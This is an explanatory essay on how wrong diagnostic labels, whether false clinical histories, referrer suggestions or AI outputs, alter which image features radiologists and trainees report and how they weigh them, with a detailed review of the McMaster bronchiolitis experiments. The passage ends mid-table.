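# How a wrong diagnosis changes the way experts explain medical images

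## Diagnoses, image features and expert explanations

Doctors rarely interpret medical images without other information. A referring colleague may have written a suspected diagnosis on the request, an earlier report may name one, or an artificial intelligence (AI) system may display one beside the image. A *label* is any diagnosis or category that a clinician sees in this way before or during the reading. A *wrong label* disagrees with the reference diagnosis, which researchers accept as correct for the case. Researchers can fairly easily count the wrong decisions that clinicians make by following wrong labels, but it is harder to find out whether a wrong label also changes clinicians' explanations. An explanation consists of the features a clinician cites and the argument they make from those features for or against a diagnosis. A feature is a visible sign in the image, such as an enlarged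 heart shadow or an irregular border.

An invented case shows how a wrong diagnosis could change an expert's explanation. A woman of seventy is short of breath, and a hospital technician takes a chest X-ray while she lies in bed. The image shows a hazy patch low in the right lung, a heart shadow at the upper limit of normal width, and slight blunting of the corner where the right lung meets the diaphragm. Two doctors read it separately. The referrer has written "pneumonia" on Dr A's request and "heart failure" on Dr B's. Dr A reports an infected patch of lung, attributes the blunted corner to a little fluid beside the infection, and doesn't mention the heart. Dr B reports an enlarged heart and attributes both the haze and the blunted corner to fluid that has backed up from it. Both explanations are coherent and cite features that are in the image. If the woman has heart failure, the wrong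 diagnosis on the request may be why Dr A left out the heart.

### What an expert explanation contains

For *Cognitive Differences in Human and AI Explanation*, Kaufman and Kirsh (2022) observed seven attending radiologists (fully qualified specialists) and six radiology residents (specialists in training) in the United States. Each participant explained about a dozen chest X-rays over a video call, as if giving a second opinion. Before each image, the researchers told the participant to imagine speaking to another attending, a resident or a medical student. They then transcribed the explanations and sorted the words and phrases by function.

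Most of the argument consists of three steps. The speaker first points to a region of the image, often just calling it "this blob". The speaker then gives what is visible there a technical name, such as "ground-glass opacity", a hazy whitening of the lung. Radiologists call this a finding. Finally, the speaker uses the findings to infer an impression, which is a statement about disease, such as COVID-19 pneumonia. Speakers also hedge ("might be"), offer alternatives, propose further tests and, mostly for students, explain the basics of reading an X-ray. *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning* (Kaufman and Kirsh, 2023), a shorter account of the same study, compares the sequence to step-by-step reasoning in language, with regions of the image serving as some of the premises.

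The same finding can support different impressions. Ground-glass opacity, for example, can come from infection, chronic disease of the lung's supporting tissue or acute damage to the air sacs, so experts need information from outside the image to help them choose a diagnosis. In Kaufman and Kirsh's sample explanation, the phrase "given the pandemic" provides that information. A label could also legitimately provide it.

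Explanations are also short. They averaged 110 words and fewer than two distinct finding terms when the imagined listener was an attending radiologist, and 280 words and between two and three terms when it was a student. Experts therefore leave out much of what they see, and how much they leave out depends on the listener. Dr A may have noticed the heart but thought it not worth mentioning to a colleague.

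One participant described forming a hypothesis from the clinical context and then searching the image for evidence to confirm or reject it. Another first looked for areas that seemed off and then formed a hypothesis. A wrong label would presumably do more harm to someone who starts with a hypothesis, but the study cannot show this because Kaufman and Kirsh always gave participants the same clinical background (cough, fever, shortness of breath).

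### Anchoring, confirmation bias and automation bias

Psychologists distinguish several ways in which a label might mislead a reader, but radiologists tend to use the names for them loosely. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a guide to reading mammograms, puts anchoring and confirmation bias under one heading. *Cognitive Biases in Diagnostic Radiology*, from the Radiological Society of North America, also lists "diagnostic momentum" and "blind obedience" to a referrer's label. It quotes the radiologist David Larson as saying that not every item on such lists meets the strict definition of a cognitive bias. The distinctions are still worth keeping because each bias predicts something different that an experimenter could observe.

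Anchoring means that a judgement stays too close to a value or diagnosis seen first. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, trace the idea to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found in 1974 that even an irrelevant starting value drew later judgements towards it. Where the judgement is a number, researchers can measure the pull as the *weight of advice*:

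weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here I is the reader's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate. A pathologist who first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Going about halfway towards well-meant, independent advice is generally rational, as Rosbach and colleagues note. Labels also carry information. The review *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* lists a 1986 experiment in which six readers interpreted 43 chest X-rays significantly more accurately with a tentative diagnosis than with only the patient's age and sex. Movement towards a label therefore does not prove anchoring. An effect of timing would be better evidence. Suppose some readers see the label before the image and others see it only after writing down a first impression. If both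 groups report the same features but the early label shifts the diagnosis more, anchoring is the natural explanation.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice or give more weight to evidence for a diagnosis already in mind. It leads experts to treat image features unevenly. A biased expert would give the hazy patch more attention or importance and the heart less when the diagnosis is "pneumonia", and would give the heart more when it is "heart failure". Detecting this requires a record of individual features.

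Automation bias means following a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Rosbach and colleagues divide the resulting errors into commission, where the user adopts a wrong output, and omission, where the user misses a problem because the system did not flag it. A common measure counts the cases in which a reader was right alone and then switched to the machine's wrong answer. But anchoring could produce the same switch, and Rosbach and colleagues describe anchoring on a machine's advice as a facet of automation bias. A dependence on the source would distinguish automation bias. The same wrong label should mislead more readers when they believe a machine produced it, and those readers should check the image less. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, argued that automated cues make people less likely to make the effort to seek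 other diagnostic information.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians written advice on chest X-rays, attributed either to an AI system or to an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice lowered accuracy, and the attribution made no significant difference. In *Augmentation or erosion*, Sánchez (2026) looks at harm from wrong AI output in general and finds only single studies or studies with limited designs, including a mammography experiment on automation bias.

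### Four points at which a wrong label could act

The biases are explanations of the effect. Describing the effect itself requires asking which part of the reading changed. Dr A didn't mention the heart, and that omission could have arisen at any of four points, each of which has to be measured separately.

| What the label may change | How Dr A could lose the heart | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Where the clinician looks | Dr A's eyes never settle on the heart's border | Gaze recording |
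| Whether an ambiguous mark counts as a feature | Dr A looks at the border and takes it for normal | Checklist of features, each marked present or absent |
| Which features the clinician mentions | Dr A thinks the heart large but leaves it out | Free report, spoken or written |
| How the clinician weighs the features | Dr A mentions a large heart and treats it as beside the point | Rating of how strongly the features support each diagnosis |

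Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without boxes marking suspected nodules. With the boxes, the radiologists' eyes reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner and stayed on it 1.3 seconds longer. The researchers analysed gaze only where the box was correct, so their results show that a box redirects the eyes but don't show how a wrong box affects them.

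Experts can look at a feature without recognizing it. *Spatial and time domain analysis of eye-tracking data* describes how Harold Kundel and his colleagues sorted the errors radiologists made when searching chest X-rays for lung cancer. In 30% of the errors, the radiologist never fixated on the abnormality. In 25% they fixated on it but attached no meaning to it, and in 45% they fixated on it and actively dismissed it. The radiologist had therefore looked at the abnormality in 70% of the errors, but a gaze record alone cannot show whether they overlooked it or rejected it.

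A checklist can partly show which features a reader recognises, because the reader has to answer about the heart even if they would otherwise have passed over it. A 1992 experiment with chest X-rays and false clinical histories recorded features directly. But a printed line reading "enlarged heart" may prompt the reader to look again. A free report avoids this problem, but such reports are often brief, as Kaufman and Kirsh found, so a doctor who doesn't mention a feature may have missed it or simply not bothered to report it. Ratings come closest to showing how doctors weigh features, provided that researchers also know which features each doctor accepted. If two doctors tick the same boxes and one puts the chance of pneumonia at 80% and the other at 30%, they differ in how they weigh the signs. Without the checklist, the same percentages could reflect a difference at any earlier step, such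 as whether each doctor noticed a feature.

With any instrument, a reader who has already settled on pneumonia may tick the features that go with it. The list then looks like the reason for the diagnosis, when it is partly a result of it.

### The crossed design

Whichever measurement researchers choose, they need to know what result the same image would have produced under another label. A crossed design provides this comparison by randomly assigning some readers to see the image with the right label and others to see it with a wrong one. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* similarly proposes measuring anchoring by including preselected examples with deliberately different primers.

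A little notation shows what goes wrong otherwise. Write R(X, wrong) for the share of readers who report an enlarged heart on image X under the wrong label, and R(X, right) for the share under the right one. A crossed study measures the label's effect directly, as R(X, wrong) − R(X, right). Suppose instead that image X always carries a wrong label and another image, Y, always carries a right one. The researchers can then compute only

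R(X, wrong) − R(Y, right) = [R(X, wrong) − R(X, right)] + [R(X, right) − R(Y, right)]

The left-hand bracket is the effect of the label, and the right-hand bracket is the difference between the two images. We cannot subtract that difference because nobody saw X with its correct label. It may well be large, because ambiguous images are more likely to be both mislabeled and misread.

In *Do it Like the Doctor*, Smith, Zhang and MacLellan (2022) asked two doctors to think aloud while explaining four short ultrasound videos of the lung, each already labelled. "Sliding" meant that the lung's lining moved normally; "no sliding" suggested a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and chest wall. The researchers had flipped two of the four labels. On the normal video mislabelled "no sliding", one doctor saw clear sliding. The other saw half sliding and half not, and suspected a pneumothorax.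 The label may have influenced him, or the video may be hard to read. Both doctors also doubted a correct "sliding" label on another video. Because they saw the same labels on every video, the transcripts can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

Larger studies can have the same gap. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tracked the gaze of 56 clinically trained participants over 24 chest X-rays, with wrong AI advice on six. Participants looked back and forth between the advice and the image more often when the advice was wrong. But everyone received wrong advice on the same six images, and the researchers adjusted for image difficulty only with a rough score they had assigned themselves. Han and colleagues add that gaze does not by itself demonstrate diagnostic reasoning.

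The term "fully crossed" has a second use that can mislead. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, it means that every radiologist read the same 90 X-rays in every condition, with and without AI. The AI result was wrong on 12 of the images and right on the other 78. Readers can therefore compare the effects of a wrong result and no result on the same image, though the reading without AI always came first. They cannot compare a wrong result with a right one on the same image.

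Gaube and colleagues did cross their labels. All 265 physicians saw the same eight X-rays, and chance determined which two came with wrong advice. Radiologists were 40% more accurate with right advice than with wrong, and physicians in internal and emergency medicine 38%. Because the images were the same, the advice must account for the gap. (Nobody read the cases without advice, so the gap combines the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice.)

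The experiment still provides little evidence about explanations. Physicians stated whether they agreed with the advised diagnosis and, if not, gave another. They also rated how far they agreed with the advised findings, but the researchers included that rating in an overall score for the quality of the advice and did not ask which features the physicians themselves saw. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the advice could have anchored physicians and drawn their attention to features that fitted it. The data are equally compatible with physicians having seen all the features and deferred to the adviser.

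A final diagnosis does not show how the expert reached it. Dr A could answer "pneumonia" after overlooking the heart, after judging it normal, or while privately thinking it enlarged but trusting the referrer more. The explanation can also change while the diagnosis stays the same. Had Dr B received the wrong label, Dr B might have rejected it and diagnosed heart failure, but still reported an infected patch of lung that no one would have reported without the word "pneumonia" on the request. Counting only final diagnoses would make it look as if the label had no effect on that reading.

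## Radiologists given a false clinical history

In *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology* (1992), Norman, Brooks and colleagues showed radiologists the same chest X-rays of children with different clinical histories, and used a checklist to record the features the radiologists reported. The team worked at McMaster University in Canada and included two radiologists.

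Norman and colleagues doubted doctors' accounts of their own reasoning. A typical account lists the features first and then introduces the diagnosis with "therefore" or "so I conclude", as if the doctor had gathered the features with no diagnosis in mind. Statistical models of diagnosis are usually built on the same assumption, combining features into a diagnosis with no step in which a provisional diagnosis could alter the features. In practice, a doctor may not mention a feature until well into a consultation, after naming the diagnosis it supports.

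The test case was bronchiolitis, a viral inflammation of the small airways that affects very young children. Radiologists look for five features: overinflated lungs (hyperinflation), thickened airway walls, streaks around the hilum (a central structure of the lung), collapse of part of the lung, and consolidation, where fluid or pus fills the air spaces. Asthma, pneumonia, heart failure or an inhaled peanut could also cause any one of these. The radiologists had no strong reason to resist the diagnosis, because a false alarm does little harm when doctors usually just watch the child.

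### Features that change together

In Experiment 1, three leading paediatric radiologists from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto read 50 chest X-rays twice, a week apart. Half the films came from children with bronchiolitis and half from children without it. The radiologists received no history and were not asked for a diagnosis. They marked each of the five features as present, absent or equivocal.

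This produced 150 pairs of readings, each made up of one radiologist's two readings of the same film. If a radiologist judges every feature separately, a change of mind about one feature shouldn't predict which way they change their mind about another. The table covers the pairs in which the radiologist changed their mind about at least two features. Its last column shows how often all the changes would go the same way, towards bronchiolitis or away from it, if each were an independent coin toss.

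| Features that changed | Pairs of readings | All changes in the same direction | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 25 | 14 |
| 3 | 34 | 23 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 25 | 20 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 14 | 1 |

Each time they read a film, the radiologists apparently formed an overall impression and judged the doubtful features to match it. A wish to look consistent is unlikely to be the reason, since they had no public diagnosis to defend. They also had not simply become stricter by the second week, because of the 20 pairs in which four features changed together, 11 changed in one direction and 9 in the other. All three radiologists showed the same general pattern. Anatomy may explain some of the link, since one smudge could pass for both a thickened airway wall and a streak, but it is harder to see how a single smudge could change all five entries.

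The readings were also unstable. In half of the pairs of readings, the radiologist changed at least three features, and in about a tenth, all five. Weighted kappa, a standard measure of agreement, expresses agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the maximum possible. For hyperinflation, it was between 0.56 and 0.65 between each radiologist's two readings, and 0.48 between radiologists. These figures are ordinary for radiology, but Norman and colleagues call them optimistic because kappa is calculated one feature at a time and ignores the tendency of features to change together.

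Radiologists also reported some features on up to 30% of the normal films, counting equivocal calls. The two radiologists on the team thought this rate suspiciously high. The checklist and the many obvious cases may have led the readers to treat every film as possible bronchiolitis. To test whether an expectation could make readers report more features, the researchers had to change the expectation themselves.

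### The same films with two histories

For Experiment 2, Norman and colleagues used the disagreements in Experiment 1 to pick 26 ambiguous films, 12 from children with bronchiolitis and 14 from children without it. They prepared two envelopes for each film, one with the history "fever, cough, and tachypnea" (fast breathing), which suggests bronchiolitis, and the other with "preoperative screen in a well child". Four expert paediatric radiologists took part, including two who had been in Experiment 1 more than a year earlier. In a crossed design, two of the four read each ambiguous film with the suggestive history and the other two read it with the healthy one.

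The other 24 films were clearly normal or clearly abnormal and always came with a true history, because a healthy child's history attached to an obviously diseased lung would have revealed that some histories were false. For the same reason, the first seven films all came from this group. The experts filled in the five-feature checklist and then rated the likelihood of bronchiolitis from −3 (definitely absent) to +3 (definitely present). The scale had no zero, so they had to lean one way.

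Experiment 3 repeated the procedure with four first-year radiology residents, who had about eight months of specialty training. The table gives the average results for the ambiguous films, counting equivocal features as reported.

| Child's true condition | History shown | Features, experts | Features, residents | Rating, experts | Rating, residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronchiolitis | Suggestive | 1.79 | 2.29 | −0.83 | 0.27 |
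| Bronchiolitis | Healthy | 1.50 | 1.79 | −1.37 | −1.12 |
| Normal | Suggestive | 1.36 | 1.54 | −0.80 | −0.57 |
| Normal | Healthy | 0.67 | 0.89 | −1.84 | −1.57 |

With the suggestive history, radiologists reported on average about half a feature more per film, and their rating of the diagnosis rose by between half a point and one point. The higher rating is unsurprising, because a history of fever and cough suggests bronchiolitis. The extra features are more interesting, because radiologists normally offer features as evidence from the film, and here a line of text on an envelope changed the features they reported.

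The experts' average rating stayed below zero in all four conditions, meaning that they leaned against bronchiolitis even when the history suggested it. Yet with the suggestive history, they reported twice as many features of bronchiolitis on the normal films as they did with the healthy history. The researchers might have recorded little change if they had asked only whether the patient had bronchiolitis.

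The radiologists were unsure about some of the extra features they reported. When Norman and colleagues excluded these equivocal calls, the experts' results showed the same trend but were no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09). For experts and residents combined, the effect remained significant (p < 0.01). A suggestive history therefore seems to do more than make radiologists unsure about features they would otherwise call absent.

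The history influenced residents about as much as experts. The difference between the groups was not significant, but with four readers in each, the study could have detected only a large one. Experts were better at separating the clearly normal films from the clearly abnormal ones, but the history still influenced them, even though they were at the top of their field. Norman and colleagues suggest that training should spend less time on which features go with which disease and more on where features come from and how readers interpret them.

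### How a history gets counted twice

On the ambiguous films, a reported feature gave the doctor reading the report weaker evidence of bronchiolitis, on average, when the radiologist had seen the suggestive history than when they had seen the healthy one. With the suggestive history, the experts reported a given feature on 32% of the bronchiolitis films and 28% of the normal ones, averaged over the five features. With the healthy history, they did so on 34% and 14%.

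The strength of a feature as evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(feature reported | bronchiolitis) / P(feature reported | normal)

Under the suggestive history it is 0.32 / 0.28, or about 1.14. Under the healthy history it is 0.34 / 0.14, or about 2.43. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

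If the probability of bronchiolitis starts at 50%, a feature reported under the healthy history raises it to about 71%, while the same feature reported under the suggestive history raises it only to about 53%. Under the suggestive history, the radiologist would probably have reported the feature whether or not the child was ill, so the report adds little information. A feature's absence from the report is also weaker evidence under the suggestive history, lowering the probability only to about 49%, compared with about 43% under the healthy history.

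(The percentages for the bronchiolitis films don't quite match the feature counts in the paper. Dividing the experts' counts by five gives 36% under the suggestive history and 30% under the healthy one, which reverses the order. The likelihood ratios then come to about 1.3 and 2.2, so the contrast is smaller but still there.)

A doctor who ignores the difference will count the history twice. Suppose a doctor thinks bronchiolitis and a normal chest equally likely before hearing the history, and that fever, cough and fast breathing favour bronchiolitis by four to one, a ratio invented for this example. The history raises the probability of bronchiolitis to 80%. The radiologist, who has read the same history, then reports thickened airway walls. If the doctor gives this feature a likelihood ratio of 2.43, the odds rise to 9.7 to 1, or about 91%. With the correct ratio of 1.14, they rise to only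 about 4.6 to 1, or 82%. The extra nine percentage points come from the history, which the doctor had already taken into account.

A second reported feature makes the error worse. Using 2.43 twice gives about 96%, whereas using 1.14 twice gives about 84%. Both calculations assume the two features are independent once we know whether the child is ill, and Experiment 1 gives good reason to doubt that.

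Suppose the history belongs to another child and the patient is well. The doctor, already 80% confident in the wrong diagnosis, becomes more confident after reading the report. The history influenced the reading of the film, so much of the agreement between the two comes from the original mistake, but the doctor sees them as separate sources.

### How far the result extends

Among the experts, the history made a large difference on the normal films (28% against 14%) and almost none on the bronchiolitis films (32% against 34%). The example above relies on this pattern, which Norman and colleagues call "resolutely borderline". The pattern was significant when they analysed the features individually (p = 0.01), but not when they analysed the total number reported on each film.

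The asymmetry is a clue to how the history affects readers. If the history only makes them more willing to call a doubtful mark a feature, the rates should rise on both diseased and normal films. If it changes how well they tell the two apart, the gap between the rates should change. There is a hint in the experts' data that they told the films apart less well when given the suggestive history, but none in the residents' data.

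Double counting doesn't depend on how this question is resolved. Under the suggestive history, the residents reported 2.29 features on bronchiolitis films and 1.54 on normal films, a ratio of about 1.5. Under the healthy history, they reported 1.79 and 0.89, a ratio of about 2.0. A reported feature was therefore weaker evidence under the suggestive history, as it was for the experts, though the difference was smaller for the residents. When readers become more willing to report a feature, they report it on more healthy children, so it is less useful for telling sick children from healthy ones.

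The small number of readers is a more basic weakness. The statistical tests treated the films as the sample, so they support the conclusion that these eight people would behave similarly on other ambiguous films, but they give much weaker evidence about other radiologists. *Effect of Clinical History on the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs* (Babcook, Norman and Coblentz, 1993) reported the same effect with the same design, but the two papers share authors, so it provides only weak independent confirmation.

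Neither paper can fully explain the direction of the effect. Babcook and colleagues conclude that a bronchiolitis history makes radiologists apparently see features even on normal films, but the healthy history might instead have led them to dismiss marks they would otherwise have reported. Distinguishing these explanations would require the same readers to see the films with no history. The closest comparison is Experiment 1, which used partly different readers and found no evidence that the suggestive history increased false calls above the level without a history. Norman and colleagues add that Experiment 1 is a poor neutral baseline because everything about the task already pointed to bronchiolitis. They expect a suggestive history to have more effect in a clinic that sees many different diseases.

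A later experiment did include readings without a history. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, 33 radiologists searched 47 chest X-rays for signs of cancer. Ten of the films contained a single nodule, a small rounded spot. Each radiologist read the set under two of three conditions: a history of previous cancer, no history, or a statement that the person was applying for a visa. The ten who read under both the cancer and visa histories correctly cleared a median of 54% of the nodule-free films when given the cancer history and 70% when given the visa history. Neither history produced a significant difference from no history. Expectation evidently matters when the two histories suggest opposite results, but the study doesn't establish whether the cancer history, the visa history or both changed the readings. It also measured whether readers marked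 a nodule, so the feature and the finding were practically the same.

Wrong information doesn't always lead readers to report features that aren't there. In *Tentative diagnoses facilitate the detection of diverse lesions in chest radiographs* (1986), Berbaum, Franken and colleagues gave readers plausible but incorrect prompts and found very few false positives. The choice of images may explain why Norman and colleagues found otherwise. They deliberately tested false histories only on films that experts had already found hard to agree about, and not on clear ones. Their result therefore applies to uncertain features, and gives no reason to think that a radiologist would report a collapsed lung on a plainly normal X-ray because of a false history.

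All five items on the checklist were features of bronchiolitis, so the researchers could see whether a history led radiologists to report more or fewer signs of that disease, but not whether it led them to miss signs of another. Doctors can confuse heart failure with bronchiolitis, for example, but the form had no item for an enlarged heart. The experiment therefore shows how Dr A might come to report an extra sign of pneumonia, but it doesn't explain why Dr A left out the enlarged heart.

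Finally, the referrer listed symptoms, "fever, cough, and tachypnea", without naming a disease. This probably mattered little here, since the participants themselves called the work "the bronchiolitis study", but a named diagnosis could have a stronger effect. Other researchers have tested named diagnoses with photographs and electrocardiograms.

Evidence from ordinary adult cases is mostly about radiologists' decisions. The University of Washington's *Interpreting mammograms* (1996) describes how Joann Elmore and colleagues had ten radiologists read mammograms from the same 100 women twice, five months apart, once with a detailed history and once with only the woman's age. They then showed five of the cases a third time with a deliberately false history. On average, four of the ten radiologists changed their diagnosis and one changed a recommendation about biopsy. The false history may not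 have caused all four changes in diagnosis, because radiologists also change their minds without any new information, as Experiment 1 showed. The figures also don't show which features of the breast, if any, the radiologists reinterpreted.

### When reading in context is reasonable

Norman and colleagues argue that being influenced by a history is not in itself a mistake, because many signs have both harmless and serious causes, and an expert has to decide which is at work. A heart shadow can look enlarged because the patient has turned slightly to one side. The blood level of creatinine, which can indicate kidney disease, also depends on body mass, protein in the diet and pregnancy. The same reading can be normal in one person and alarming in another, so a doctor who ignored the context would misread it.

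A faint streak beside the hilum might be inflammation or an ordinary blood vessel. Inflammation is more likely if the child is feverish and breathing fast, and a vessel is more likely if the child is well and awaiting an operation. A radiologist who reports the streak in the first case and ignores it in the second will usually be right both times, provided that the histories are usually true. Norman and colleagues therefore see no reason to call the history's influence improper when radiologists receive valid histories.

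One model of how this might happen comes from cognitive psychology. James McClelland and David Rumelhart proposed in 1981 that evidence about letters helps a reader identify a word, and that the partly identified word helps the reader identify the letters. Most people can read a smudged letter more easily inside a familiar word. Norman and colleagues suggest that features and diagnoses may depend on each other in the same way. They contrast this with simpler models in which context affects the final decision but not the evidence.

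*The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* finds that most of the studies it reviewed favour giving radiologists true clinical information, with benefits for accuracy, clinical relevance and confidence. Researchers quoted in Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?* offer a likely reason: the history gives radiologists a probability of disease before they see the image. They then combine this probability with what the image shows.

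But better diagnoses don't prove that radiologists see features more accurately. A radiologist could learn nothing extra from the film, add a true history to the final judgement, and still be right more often. Norman and colleagues make this point about the earlier experiments, in which, they write, the history always agreed with the final diagnosis. (That overlooks the incorrect prompts used by Berbaum and colleagues.)

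The defence also assumes that whoever uses the report knows that the features it describes already reflect the history. If the referring doctor wrote "fever" on the request and then treats the streak as new evidence, the two doctors together count the fever twice, although neither has reasoned badly from what they know.

A feature can also matter regardless of the diagnosis. For example, a partly collapsed lung may call for physiotherapy whatever the cause. If a radiologist reports a doubtful collapse mainly because the history suggests bronchiolitis, the child may be treated for something that isn't there. A reassuring history could also lead a radiologist to dismiss a real collapse. Norman and colleagues recognise the danger of explaining away every awkward observation and argue that experts must restrain the habit, as scientists must when a result contradicts a favourite theory.

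Clinical context misleads most obviously when the history is false. A history helps a radiologist interpret a doubtful mark only because a true history is more likely with some diseases than with others. In the experiment, histories were assigned to ambiguous films at random, so they carried no information about the child's condition. The radiologists couldn't know this and used the histories as they would at work. That may have been reasonable, but the features they reported under a false history were still misleading.

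A label can fail in a less obvious way when it comes from the same image. A child's fever gives the radiologist information that isn't in the X-ray. An AI system that looks only at the X-ray adds another interpretation of it, and may well make errors on the same ambiguous films that the radiologist finds difficult. Its label can still be useful if the system is accurate, but the argument for using symptoms to interpret a doubtful streak doesn't automatically apply to it.

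Elmore and colleagues suggest that radiologists examine the mammogram and form a first impression before reading the history, so that they have both an independent reading and the history. *Errors in Radiology* gives similar advice but warns that ignorance of a patient's past also causes errors. For example, radiotherapy can inflame and scar the lung, and a radiologist who doesn't know about the treatment may misread the result. David Larson told RSNA, the North American radiology society, that reviewing the history and earlier reports is one of the best defences against bias. These recommendations are compatible. The history can't influence a feature list written before the radiologist reads it, so another doctor can combine the list with the history without counting the history twice.

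### Looking at an abnormality and still getting it wrong

Norman and colleagues did not record where the radiologists looked, so a healthy history could have led an expert either to skip part of the film or to look at a doubtful streak and judge it harmless.

In *Seeing isn't necessarily believing* (Fawver, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), 21 radiologists wore eye-tracking equipment while dictating their findings on 16 X-ray cases involving bones, joints or muscles. In some cases, the researchers had replaced the patient's history with one that pointed away from the correct diagnosis. These misleading histories reduced diagnostic accuracy by about 40%. More experienced radiologists were more accurate overall, but the false histories biased both them and the less experienced radiologists, which fits the earlier result with residents and experts. The researchers found no systematic differences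 between the two groups' eye movements.

Most of the errors were what Fawver and colleagues call judgement errors, in which the radiologist's eyes had rested on the abnormality for more than a second but the diagnosis was still wrong. These errors seem to have arisen when the radiologists decided what they were looking at or what it meant. The false histories are therefore unlikely to have worked mainly by keeping the radiologists' eyes away from the abnormality.

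The finding that most errors were judgement errors is weaker evidence about the effect of a false history than it may appear. Harold Kundel's work on lung cancer found that radiologists often look at abnormalities and dismiss them even without a misleading history, so a majority of judgement errors is close to what one would expect anyway. The evidence would be stronger if judgement errors rose, without a similar rise in search errors, when the same cases were given false histories instead of true ones. How much of the 40% loss of accuracy the histories caused also depends on whether the cases with false histories were otherwise as easy as the rest.

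Time spent looking is also only a rough guide to what someone has recognised. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes the rule that Kundel and his colleague Calvin Nodine used when a radiologist looked within 2.8 degrees of a nodule but missed it. If the look lasted less than 600 milliseconds, they called the error a failure of recognition. If it lasted longer, they assumed the radiologist had recognised the nodule and then made a wrong decision about it. Fawver and colleagues' one-second threshold could be read in a similar way. But a long look may also mean that the radiologist was struggling to identify the mark, or was examining something next to it.

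Radiologists can look directly at something without noticing it. *Visual Illusions in Radiology* describes a well-known experiment in which researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of a small nodule, into a scan that 24 radiologists were searching for nodules. Twenty of them failed to notice it, and most of those had looked directly at it. Their failure was clearly in recognising the gorilla rather than in judging its importance.

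A person can also see a mark clearly and assign it to the wrong structure. Norman and colleagues cite Alan Lesgold and his team, who observed residents unable to see an area as collapsed lung because they had already taken it for a normal artery. The residents were looking in the right place, and more time might not have helped. It makes little sense to ask whether this was a failure of seeing or judging, because the doctor's decision about what the mark is determines which feature the doctor sees.

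Expectations also affect how radiologists search an image. In *Does Expectation of Abnormality Affect the Search Pattern of Radiologists*, Littlefair, Brennan and colleagues (2017) gave 17 experienced radiologists the same 57 chest X-rays with information that led them to expect many abnormalities, few abnormalities or an unknown number. When the radiologists expected few abnormalities, they searched for less time than when they expected many, and spent less time looking at the nodules they correctly identified. A reassuring history could therefore lead a radiologist to spend less time looking at a doubtful mark.

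*Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* describes earlier work by Warren Reed and colleagues, who asked 22 radiologists to read the same 30 chest X-rays twice. Fifteen contained nodules, but the researchers told some readers that there were 9 and others that there were 22. Readers who expected more nodules looked at more places and took longer, but their overall accuracy changed little. Since radiologists can search differently without much change in accuracy, a change in gaze after a false history can't on its own explain a wrong diagnosis.

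Fawver and colleagues come closest to observing the error as it happens, but they mainly report diagnoses and gaze. They do not compare the features that radiologists dictated for the same case under true and false histories. To locate the error more precisely, researchers would need to combine Fawver and colleagues' eye tracking with the checklist and crossed histories of the bronchiolitis study.

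## Patient photographs and ECGs shown with a wrong suggested diagnosis

For *Effect of a Diagnostic Suggestion on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2001), Vicki LeBlanc, Geoffrey Norman and Lee Brooks, also at McMaster University, suggested a specific diagnosis instead of listing symptoms, as the envelopes in the bronchiolitis experiments had. They showed medical students and residents photographs of patients from medical textbooks. Participants first judged how plausible the suggested diagnosis was, which was either correct or a plausible alternative, and then gave their own, which didn't have to match.

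*Producing Biased Diagnoses With Unambiguous Stimuli* (Hannah and Brooks, 2006) reports that evaluating a diagnosis shifted the probability of accepting it by 20 to 70 percentage points. Participants also became more likely to report features that fit the suggested diagnosis. The diseases were fairly well known, such as stomach cancer, lupus (in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues) and Cushing's disease (an excess of the hormone cortisol). Textbooks presumably choose photographs that show a disease well, whereas Norman and colleagues had picked their X-rays because experts disagreed about them. Suggestions can therefore change which features people report even when the images weren't chosen for being difficult.

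### Mentioning a sign and deciding what it is

A student who sees a photograph of a woman with a full, reddened face, and has just considered Cushing's disease, might report a "moon face" and flushed cheeks. A student who has just considered lupus might report a butterfly rash, the red patch over the cheeks and nose that often comes with the disease, and not mention the shape of the face. In this example, the suggested diagnosis determines both whether the student mentions the full face and what the student calls the redness.

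For her doctoral thesis, *The influence of a tentative diagnosis on the identification of features*, LeBlanc (2000) biased participants towards either the correct diagnosis or an alternative. She then asked them to identify clinical signs in photographs of patients or in electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity. The suggestion changed how likely participants were to report relevant signs and how they identified ambiguous ones. A renamed sign can be harder for a colleague to correct than an omitted one. If red cheeks are reported as a "butterfly rash", for example, the description already favours lupus.

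In an earlier master's thesis, *The Effects of Manipulating the Degree of Belief in a Diagnostic Hypothesis* (1996), LeBlanc studied which signs medical students mention. Fifty-eight students looked at 16 head-and-shoulder photographs and listed every clinically important feature they could see. Some first read a short case history and one suggested diagnosis, which was always correct. Others read the history with five possible diagnoses, and others read it and proposed their own. LeBlanc gave the remaining students no history and asked them to avoid reaching any diagnosis. A specialist in internal medicine had decided which signs of each disease were visible in the photograph and which were absent.

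| Diagnosis in the student's mind | Visible signs of the disease listed | Absent signs of the disease listed |
|---|---|---|
| One suggested | 59% | 11% |
| Five suggested | 50% | 11% |
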